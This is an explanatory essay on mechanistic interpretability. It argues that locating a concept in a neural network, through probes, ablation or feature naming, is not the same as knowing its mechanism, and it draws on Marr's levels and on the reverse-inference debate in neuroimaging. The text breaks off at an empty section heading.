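# Localization without mechanism: what finding a concept inside a neural network does and does not show

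## Knowing where and knowing how

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers in a language model, so no one has written down the procedure that turns a question into an answer. Researchers have to recover it from the finished network. Much of what they have found concerns location, such as a layer where true statements look different from false ones, a few components whose removal spoils a skill, or a pattern of activity that makes a chatbot refuse a request. Localization means finding which part of a network or brain carries a concept or affects a behaviour. A mechanism consists of not only the parts but also the operation each performs and how these combine to produce the behaviour.

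Suppose researchers can point to the place where a model represents truth. Do they then know how the model arrives at its answers?

A recent experiment suggests they may not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 logic problems. For each one, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a flipped negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's internal numbers, on layer 18 of the model. Tested on logical structures absent from its own training data, the probe scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means that every valid conclusion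 ranks above every invalid one.

The verdict is present in layer 18, but the model answers YES to everything. The probe result doesn't show whether later layers fail to use the verdict, or pass it along and the error occurs at the end. To find out, Villuri and colleagues traced the verdict to the output, where the model scores each possible next word. The gap between the YES and NO scores already ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well (0.89). But the whole distribution of gaps lay on the YES side of the cut-off, about 4.6 standard deviations above it. Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

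Other such cases may have a different cause, even when the probes are equally good. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models factual questions and found that a probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the models' own word probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the probe put the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A badly placed cut-off doesn't obviously explain these results, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking.

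### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a stack of layers. The numbers a network computes at some layer for a given input are its activation there. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the list for "she" can pick up something from a name ten words back. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms one position at a time, and researchers often credit it with retrieving stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

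$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$

where $h'_\ell$ is the running total after attention has added its share. The name for this running total is the residual stream. Components add to it and don't wipe it clean, so something an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later whether or not anything uses it.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in an activation. Researchers read the weighted sum, $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$, as the strength of a concept. Steering means adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour.

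Truth has a direction of this sort, or something close to one. Probes separate true from false statements in many models, and steering along the direction makes a model more or less likely to give factual completions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from the fact that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, so a single direction doesn't capture truth. It then investigates which component builds the direction, which a probe doesn't show.

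Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, observed that despite the work on probing and steering, the field still had no satisfying account of how a model computes a direction that encodes truth. They built a one-layer toy model whose computation they could follow. Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute ("capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British"). Either both attributes were correct or the researchers drew both at random, so a false first attribute meant that the second was random too.

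The toy network learned to look up the correct attribute for the first subject and subtract the attribute it had received. When the two match, as in a true statement, the terms largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than when they differ. A normalisation step then divides the vector by its length, which makes the prediction for the second attribute sharper after a true statement and flatter after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear separator between true and false exists at the first attribute with this normalisation step but not without it.

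This explains how the direction arises by identifying the operation that produces it and what the network gains from having it, but only in a toy model. In large pretrained models, the researchers could check some of the explanation's predictions, such as whether false statements early in a text bias later ones, but they couldn't trace the same steps.

### Three levels of explanation

The standard vocabulary for this gap comes from the computational neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) explains it by describing a cash register at three levels. The top level is the problem, meaning what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules of shopping define addition. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the machine represents its inputs and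 outputs. Most cash registers use decimal digits, start from the right, and carry when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the implementation, the wires and transistors.

Marr's levels constrain each other only loosely. Several algorithms can solve the same problem, and an algorithm can run on very different hardware. Marr gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses algorithm that two builders implemented in Tinkertoys. Knowing the hardware is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm, and he urged "extreme caution" about inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons. Marr (1976) had already complained, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, that physiologists knew much about single neurons "but deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose".

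In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) place two of the most popular interpretability tools at the implementation level. These are activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes accordingly, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many candidate features. To study the algorithm, they look mostly to behaviour, such as systematic errors and similarity judgements. This sorting seems a little too strict, because a patching experiment can test an algorithm that someone has already stated. But it fairly describes what the tools deliver by themselves. According to *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a full explanation must show that the physical parts realise the algorithm and that the algorithm realises the computation.

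### A ladder of claims

Quite a lot lies between "the verdict is in layer 18" and a description of the algorithm. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, went through the history of neuroscience looking for the places where researchers had run different claims together. Their distinctions suggest a ladder:

1. The information is present in the activation.
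2. It affects the output.
3. The component performs a stated operation.
4. The operations combine into an algorithm.
5. The account holds on a stated range of inputs.

Finding information in part of a system doesn't show that the system uses that part to make a choice. In human vision, researchers can decode the category of the object a person is looking at from activity in large parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise the object.

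Showing that a component affects the output does not show how the component works. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing breaks down at once if experimenters suddenly silence one song region. If they permanently destroy the region instead, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing evidently disturbed other circuits downstream, so the size of the effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. A similar effect in language models is called self-repair. When researchers remove an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

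We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its predictive activity recovered soon after the silencing stopped. When they silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. Apparently either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A map that correctly labeled both halves would not show this.

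The claim about range is the one people most often leave unstated. An experiment covers only certain prompts and a certain model. Hu and colleagues ask what stays the same across tasks, training runs and model sizes. The evidence they cite is rather encouraging for algorithms but less so for locations. In some studies, the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and scale while the components that carried it out changed.

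They add two warnings that apply to every claim on the ladder. The first is that results depend on the method of measurement. Activation patching, for example, can give different answers depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the output. The second is that the choice of what unit to study is a guess. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. Researchers also don't have to climb the ladder in order. They can start with a proposed algorithm and then look for its parts.

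*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with rungs for association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in the same case if something had been different). Its running example is refusal. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that this is the refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against a new jailbreak.

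### Two ways to tell odd from even

Networks that give identical results can work very differently, as a made-up example shows. Two small networks each receive two digits from 0 to 9, a and b, and answer whether a + b is even. In both networks, each layer receives input only from the layer before it.

The adding network computes the sum and stores it in a unit whose value can't go above 18, the largest sum two digits can make. Its last unit then switches on if the stored number is even. The comparing network works out whether a is odd and whether b is odd, and its last unit switches on if the two answers match, so it never computes the sum. Both networks are right on all 100 pairs.

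A probe on the last unit reads the correct answer perfectly in both networks. Ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component to see what changes, also gives identical results in both. With the last unit held at zero, each network answers "odd" to every input and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. With the unit held at one, each answers "even" to every input. These experiments show that the information is present in both networks and affects their output, but they don't show which algorithm either network is running.

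The two networks give different outputs for 12 + 9, assuming that both accept larger numbers and that the odd-or-even steps work for any whole number. The adding network should store 21, but its unit stops at 18, so it wrongly outputs "even". The comparing network detects one even number and one odd, and correctly outputs "odd". Marr wrote that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" at the limits of their performance. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio used evidence of this kind to reject their first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Testing the networks on 12 + 8 would not reveal the difference, because the adding network stores 18 instead of 20 and still correctly outputs "even".

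A probe trained one layer earlier to predict the sum can also tell the networks apart, using only the digits 0 to 9. In the adding network, it succeeds on every pair. In the comparing network, that layer holds only two yes-or-no values, so the best possible probe gets the sum right for 20 of the 100 pairs, and a straight-line fit accounts for about 3% of the variation. This is still localization with the same simple tool, but here it can distinguish the algorithms because someone first wrote both down and worked out which quantity only one of them needs.

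The result is stronger evidence against the comparing network than for the adding one. A third network could memorise all 100 pairs, with a separate unit for each. A linear probe could then read off the sum perfectly by giving each unit its own weight, though the network never adds. In a real transformer, the residual stream may also still carry a and b themselves, in which case the probe can do the addition. A natural next test is to overwrite the stored sum, say from 7 to 8, and see whether the answer flips. The true algorithm may also be missing from the list of rivals. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition turned out to use Fourier transforms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites this case to show how differently networks and people can solve the same problem.

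Trained networks can be harder to explain than the invented ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that reports whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. XOR is the comparing network's last step with the answer reversed. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour. They found many that did so perfectly, and more than one consistent interpretation of what the neurons in a given subnetwork compute. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network, but tried only two candidates. For each, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed with perfect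 scores, each at several locations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is no equivalent of 12 + 9 to decide between the explanations. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues allow that a person who wants only to predict or manipulate the network may be content with any account that passes. That seems right for inputs like the ones already tested, but less so for new ones, where accounts that have agreed so far may make different predictions.

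### Why the mistake is easy to make

Researchers usually have a concept and its location in the network, rather than two rival algorithms and a convenient test case, and the location already looks like an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches to studying a network. Reverse engineering "identifies the roles of network components". The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does, and tests them. Concept-based work "identifies network components for given roles". The researcher starts with a human idea such as honesty and looks for whatever corresponds to it. Because the researcher chose the role in advance, the part already has a label when it is found, and "the honesty direction" sounds like a finding about what the part does.

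Finding a location also takes less work than finding a mechanism, so a researcher with a deadline will reasonably choose a probe. A typical probe is a logistic regression on saved activations. Barez and colleagues point out that mechanistic analysis needs more computing and more of researchers' time, and that it slows experiments. Most current methods for finding circuits (connected components said to carry out a task together) explain the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is harder to analyse.

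Locating a concept often yields an intervention that works, which makes it easy to mistake the location for the mechanism. Adding a direction can make a model refuse without showing how the model ordinarily refuses. Joshi and colleagues grant that steering identifies a control handle. But the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and steering may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use. In both parity networks, the last unit is a perfect control handle, but controlling it doesn't show how either network computes parity.

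Researchers sometimes describe a location as if they had found a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing what each method can establish with what the wording asserts. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. About one claim in eight described a mere association in the language of mechanism, typically by using "encodes" to report a successful probe. A language model did the initial labelling, and seven models repeated it with only moderate agreement. Leaving out cases that rest on conventional phrases like "the circuit" lowers the 53.5% to 47%. The study measured only wording, and Joshi and colleagues say it shouldn't count as evidence that the findings are wrong. Many researchers who write "encodes" mean only "is decodable from". Papers on circuits had the highest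 average rate of overstatement (64%) and applied papers the lowest (35%), though the sample included only seven applied papers. Applied papers mostly report whether a detector works, which may require only a location.

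## Reverse inference: naming a process from what is active

When researchers say that a feature (a unit or direction they treat as standing for one concept) "encodes" deception, readers may be tempted to conclude that the model is thinking about deception whenever the feature is active. Brain researchers call this step reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process is taking place because a region linked to it is active. The best-known analysis of it is *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), by the psychologist Russell Poldrack.

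In most brain-imaging experiments, people do a task that should engage some process, such as reading, and a scanner shows which areas become more active than in a comparison task. The result has the form "if process X is under way, area Z is active". Poldrack complained of "an epidemic" of papers that reversed this inference. Typically, researchers find area Z active in a new task, note that earlier studies found Z active during X, and conclude that the new task involves X. In one study of rats, the striatum, a deep brain structure that responds to rewards, was more active during pup suckling than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

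Inferring process X from activity in area Z is, as deduction, the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain wets the street, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have been washing a car. The inference would be valid only if area Z were never active without X. Poldrack, who acknowledged that his own papers had reasoned this way, didn't want researchers to give it up. Activity in Z is still some evidence of X, just as a wet street is some evidence of rain, and he set out to calculate how strong that evidence is.

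### What an activation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the process given the activation:

$P(X \mid Z) = \dfrac{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X) + P(Z \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)}$

Here $P(X)$ is the base rate, or prior, meaning how probable the process was, given the task, before anyone looked at the scan. The rule is easier to use with odds:

$\dfrac{P(X \mid Z)}{P(\text{not } X \mid Z)} = \dfrac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)} \times \dfrac{P(Z \mid X)}{P(Z \mid \text{not } X)}$

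The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the area's selectivity, or how much more often the area is active when the process is under way than when it isn't. If the ratio is 1, activation is no evidence of the process, even if the process always activates the area.

Poldrack estimated the ratio for language and Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe. Pessoa (2014) notes in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* that this is a favourable case for reverse inference, because the region has long been linked with language. Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a cube 20 mm wide.

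| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8.5% of the others (199 of 2,353), so the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. Someone who starts out undecided, with a prior of 0.5, should end up at

$\dfrac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$

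The odds have risen from even to 2.3 to 1, a factor of 2.3. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

A prior of 0.5 is also generous, since only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language. With that as the prior, the probability that a comparison involved language, given activity in the cube, is 166 out of 365, or 0.45. More than half of the comparisons that activated the cube were therefore about something else. With a prior of 0.1, the probability drops to 0.2. Priors are usually low, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task doesn't directly manipulate the process they want to infer.

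The result depends on how often both language and everything else activate the area. If the other comparisons had activated it half as often, the ratio would have doubled to 4.5 and the 0.69 would have become 0.82. Poldrack got the same ratio of 4.5 from real data by shrinking the cube to 4 mm, and a ratio of 1.7 with a 40 mm cube. The region that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, which is too large to be very selective. The absence of activity is even weaker evidence than its presence. On the same counts, it lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

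These figures are rough because published studies aren't a random sample of what brains do, and because the database sorted experiments under broad headings such as "language" and "attention". Poldrack thought powerful reverse inference would require a much more detailed list of mental processes. Pessoa doubts that any list will match regions one to one, since each region takes part in many functions and different regions can perform the same function.

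### Voters in the scanner

On 11 November 2007, *The New York Times* published an op-ed, "This Is Your Brain on Politics", about brain scans of potential voters who had looked at presidential candidates. Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quote several of its conclusions. People who disliked John Edwards showed activity in the insula, "a brain area associated with negative emotions", which the writers interpreted as disgust. Pictures of Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region also contains Broca's area, which is involved in language, so the activity would have supported a conclusion about language about as well as one about empathy.

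Three days later, the newspaper printed a letter from 17 cognitive neuroscientists, including Poldrack. They wrote that nobody can definitively tell whether a person is anxious or "feeling connected" from activity in a particular region, because "brain regions are typically engaged by many mental states". Arousal and positive emotions, for example, also activate the amygdala, which the op-ed had treated as a gauge of anxiety. The scientists also objected that the study had apparently not been peer-reviewed and that the op-ed gave too little detail for anyone to evaluate it.

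In 2011 the same newspaper ran an op-ed arguing that people love their iPhones, because the sight and sound of a ringing one had activated the insula, this time described as "associated with feelings of love and compassion". Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies. If it is active a third of the time when people aren't feeling love, its activity is limited evidence of love, with a likelihood ratio of at most 3 even if love always activates it.

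### Better forms of the inference

In 2011, Poldrack proposed large-scale decoding as a remedy. Software learns from thousands of studies which patterns across the whole brain go with which mental processes, so the inference doesn't rely on a researcher's memory of the literature. One project, Neurosynth, automatically collected the coordinates of activations from 5,809 papers. A classifier trained on this collection takes a new scan and picks whichever of two or more terms, such as "pain" and "working memory", fits it best. A whole-brain pattern can be selective even if no single region is, and researchers can measure how often the classifier is wrong. But choosing between a few listed terms is easier than saying what a voter feels. Decoders for narrow tasks reach high accuracy, but according to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human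 cognition*, there is little evidence that they generalise to new laboratories, experimental designs and populations.

The psychologist Florian Hutzler objected in 2014 that Poldrack had measured selectivity across all tasks, whereas a researcher needs it only for the task at hand. For example, suppose that a region is active in 60% of all experiments that involve word meaning and 30% of those that don't, a ratio of 2. In one experiment, people look at words and judge either the meaning or the typeface. The region is active on 60% of the meaning trials but only 5% of the typeface trials, because the other things that activate it, such as music or arithmetic, never come up. The ratio is now 12, so activity in the region raises a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.92 instead of 0.67.

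In the same year, the philosopher Edouard Machery defended reverse inference as a way to compare hypotheses. Activity can favour one hypothesis over another without making either probable, and only the likelihoods matter for this comparison. Insula activity favours disgust over indifference if disgust activates the insula more often, but it doesn't favour disgust over pain or craving if they activate it just as often. On this view, the voter study went wrong by not naming the rival hypotheses.

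Both defences seem right, but they help least in open-ended situations where nobody knows what else might be going on, which is where people most want to use reverse inference.

Forward inference, which Henson (2006) proposed in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, starts with rival theories and uses patterns of brain activity to choose between them. The researcher looks for two conditions that differ in some process according to one theory but not the other. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, that is evidence for the first theory.

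In Henson's example, people who recognise a word from a list they studied earlier say either that they remember seeing it or that they just know they did. One theory holds that remembering reflects a stronger memory than knowing. Another holds that the two draw on different processes, recollection and familiarity. Henson and colleagues found an area in the posterior cingulate that was more active for remembering and one in the right frontal cortex that was more active for knowing. A difference in strength alone shouldn't raise activity in one area and lower it in the other. It could if a single process excited one area and inhibited the other, so Henson also required both areas to be more active than for unstudied words.

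This method doesn't need a selective region, and it doesn't matter which areas differ, provided that the same process doesn't use different areas in the two conditions. But the conclusion may be wrong if the list of theories is incomplete. A defender of the single-process theory could reply that people check their answers more when they are unsure, and that the frontal area reflects the checking. Henson's team tested this with confidence ratings. The frontal area was most active for low-confidence answers, whether people judged the word old or new. The difference between the two areas remained, but a theory with one kind of memory and a separate checking process could explain it.

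Probing the two parity networks for the sum was a forward inference, because only one of the two stated algorithms needed the sum.

### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature in a language model, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and look for what the passages that activate the feature most have in common. If those passages are all about Colorado, they call it the Colorado feature. When the feature is active on a new prompt, they infer that the model is using the concept of Colorado. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) list reverse inference among the problems in brain imaging that they want AI researchers to learn from. They also note that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks.

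This evidence is better than Poldrack's in one respect. Brain-imaging studies start with a process and record how often a region is active, whereas top passages start with the activation and show which concept is present, as reverse inference requires. But they show this only for the strongest activations in one body of text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Someone who looked for its top passages in a collection of weather reports might well call it the tornado neuron.

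Reverse inference can also mistake a property of the text for a property of the model. A feature that is active on passages about lying may only register that the text mentions lies. If the passages that activate it most come from books and web pages, they can't show whether the model itself is lying, because the model didn't write them.

For years, researchers had little success in naming single neurons. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in the older model GPT-2, based on the passages that most activated it. To score an explanation, the team had GPT-4 use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages, then compared the predictions with the real values. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons,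 or 1.7%.

Researchers called neurons with several apparently unrelated roles polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them was superposition. When a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it can give each concept a direction across many neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread that this can arise naturally in training when each useful feature is rare in the data. Only a few features are then present at once, so the network can recover them from the mixture.

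Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than the number of neurons. Each direction is a candidate feature, which researchers name from its top passages, as they would a neuron. These features are better things to name than neurons, but researchers still need just as much further evidence to infer a process in the model from a name.

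In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google showed how much the name given to a neuron can depend on the dataset used to study it. For each of several datasets, they collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The top sentences in one dataset would share an obvious theme, so the neuron seemed to stand for a single, simple concept, but the top sentences in another dataset shared a different theme. Directions across many neurons behaved the same way. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion. They attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and they advised testing a proposed meaning on several datasets. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives these shifting explanations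 as one reason the field moved away from neurons.

### Are neurons already clean?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged a view he had helped to establish, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both share.

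Cammarata's main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit treated each sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, as a separate pole. About 90% of poles had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many jobs that seemed unrelated had developed from one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

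The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether this is one job or several depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and how broadly they define the job. Cammarata offers the number as a rough indication and says that little depends on it.

Brain researchers have had the same difficulty. Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested that a region may have a single function if it is described abstractly enough. For example, one region that seems to process word forms, animal structures and other things might simply perform "sensori-motor integration". Pessoa replies that the abstraction has to stop short of "cognitive function", or the label becomes useless. Requiring that a label predict something rules out labels broad enough to cover everything.

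The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, published in November 2026, tests labels in this way. Research agents (AI models that run experiments) wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and the team scored the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, which made the task easy. "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones almost as well as "Colorado" would.

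A harder test was to remove a neuron's activity and replace it with values that a model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because it goes beyond the data that suggested the label, but it shows only that the described text activates the neuron. Other text may activate it too.

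A label can also fail by describing only the input. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" to the model's running total, both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's output is the same in both cases, although its inputs make it seem to mix computer security with the Bible. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They, too, conclude that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

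*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports this, with its finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those sparse autoencoders produce. The old figure of 1.7% now seems a poor estimate of the share of neurons that anyone can describe.

### What the names leave out

Critics mostly dispute how much the names explain. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several reactions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, though he spoke before the companion paper appeared. Cammarata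 concedes that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the objection more precise by arguing that an explanation should predict what a model will do in new situations and tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. If a prompt mentions Colorado and the Colorado neuron fires, we have learned very little. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so its results depend heavily on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. This repeats Bolukbasi's point about BERT as a challenge to methods that work well on ordinary text.

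Named neurons have some predictive value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But a detector or a steering method can work even if no one knows how the neurons together produce the behaviour.

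The number of neurons involved makes that a serious gap. Tigges and colleagues reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron were perfectly named, nobody could work out the next word from a list of 286,000 names without knowing how the neurons combine. The study measured only how many neurons a model needs, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

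inneratom-ai also found a case where selectivity depends on who does the sorting. Some models divide their MLP blocks into many "experts", and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Neurons inside an expert look unusually selective if one measures them only on the tokens that the router sends there. In two such models, the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the cleanness therefore came from the sorting. Hutzler's argument applies here, because the neurons only ever receive the tokens that the router sends them, so their selectivity within that set is real. It just isn't evidence that they would be selective on other text. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

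### Measuring selectivity in a model

Poldrack had to estimate selectivity from other researchers' published results. With an open model, anyone can fill in the four cells of the table directly. They can record every neuron on every token, whereas a brain scanner measures blood flow in patches of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. They can run millions of passages with and without the concept, including near misses such as Utah or tornadoes for the Colorado neuron, and see how the likelihood ratio changes between weak and strong activations and between datasets. They can also set a single neuron to a chosen value while leaving the input unchanged.

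There is much less excuse for informal reverse inference in a model than in a brain. A researcher who reports that a deception feature was active could also report how often it is active when there is no deception. The base rate still matters, especially if the behaviour is rare.

Better recording doesn't help sort the passages into the two columns. Sorting is easy for Colorado, but for deception someone has to decide which passages show the model deceiving and which only mention deceit. They need evidence other than the feature itself, such as what the model outputs when it should have the correct information. Once they have labelled examples, they can train a probe to find whatever in the activations separates the two columns, instead of waiting for a feature to turn up and guessing its name.

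## Probes: information that can be read out but may not be used

With a probe, researchers choose the concept before they look inside the network. Barez and colleagues write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in networks' activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Researchers soon disputed how much these findings revealed about what the networks were doing.

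### Fitting and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 10 of a language model distinguishes past from present tense. She runs several thousand sentences through the model and saves the activation $h$ at layer 10 for each one. She labels it $y = 1$ if the main verb is in the past tense and $y = 0$ if it is in the present. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe then estimates the probability of the past tense as

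$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$

where $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\right]$

A confident wrong answer adds far more to this sum than a hesitant one. The fitted weights are a direction for the past tense. If there are more than two labels, the probe has a set of weights for each label. An MLP probe puts one or more layers of artificial neurons between the activation and the answer, so it can detect combinations that no single weighted sum can, such as two numbers having the same sign.

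The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. How much the test shows depends on how different these are from the fitting examples. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine a decoder (the usual word for a probe in brain research) trained on responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog. It should also succeed on new recordings for the same two pictures, even recordings from the retina, because any two pictures produce different responses there. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the decoder with pictures of other cats and dogs. For the same reason, a tense probe should be tested on verbs that were not used to fit it.

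A high score on a good test shows that the activation contains information correlated with the label, in a form the probe can use. It doesn't show which correlated property the probe has found. The cat decoder, for example, might depend on the shape of the ears or the eyes. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal.

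### Did the probe do the work?

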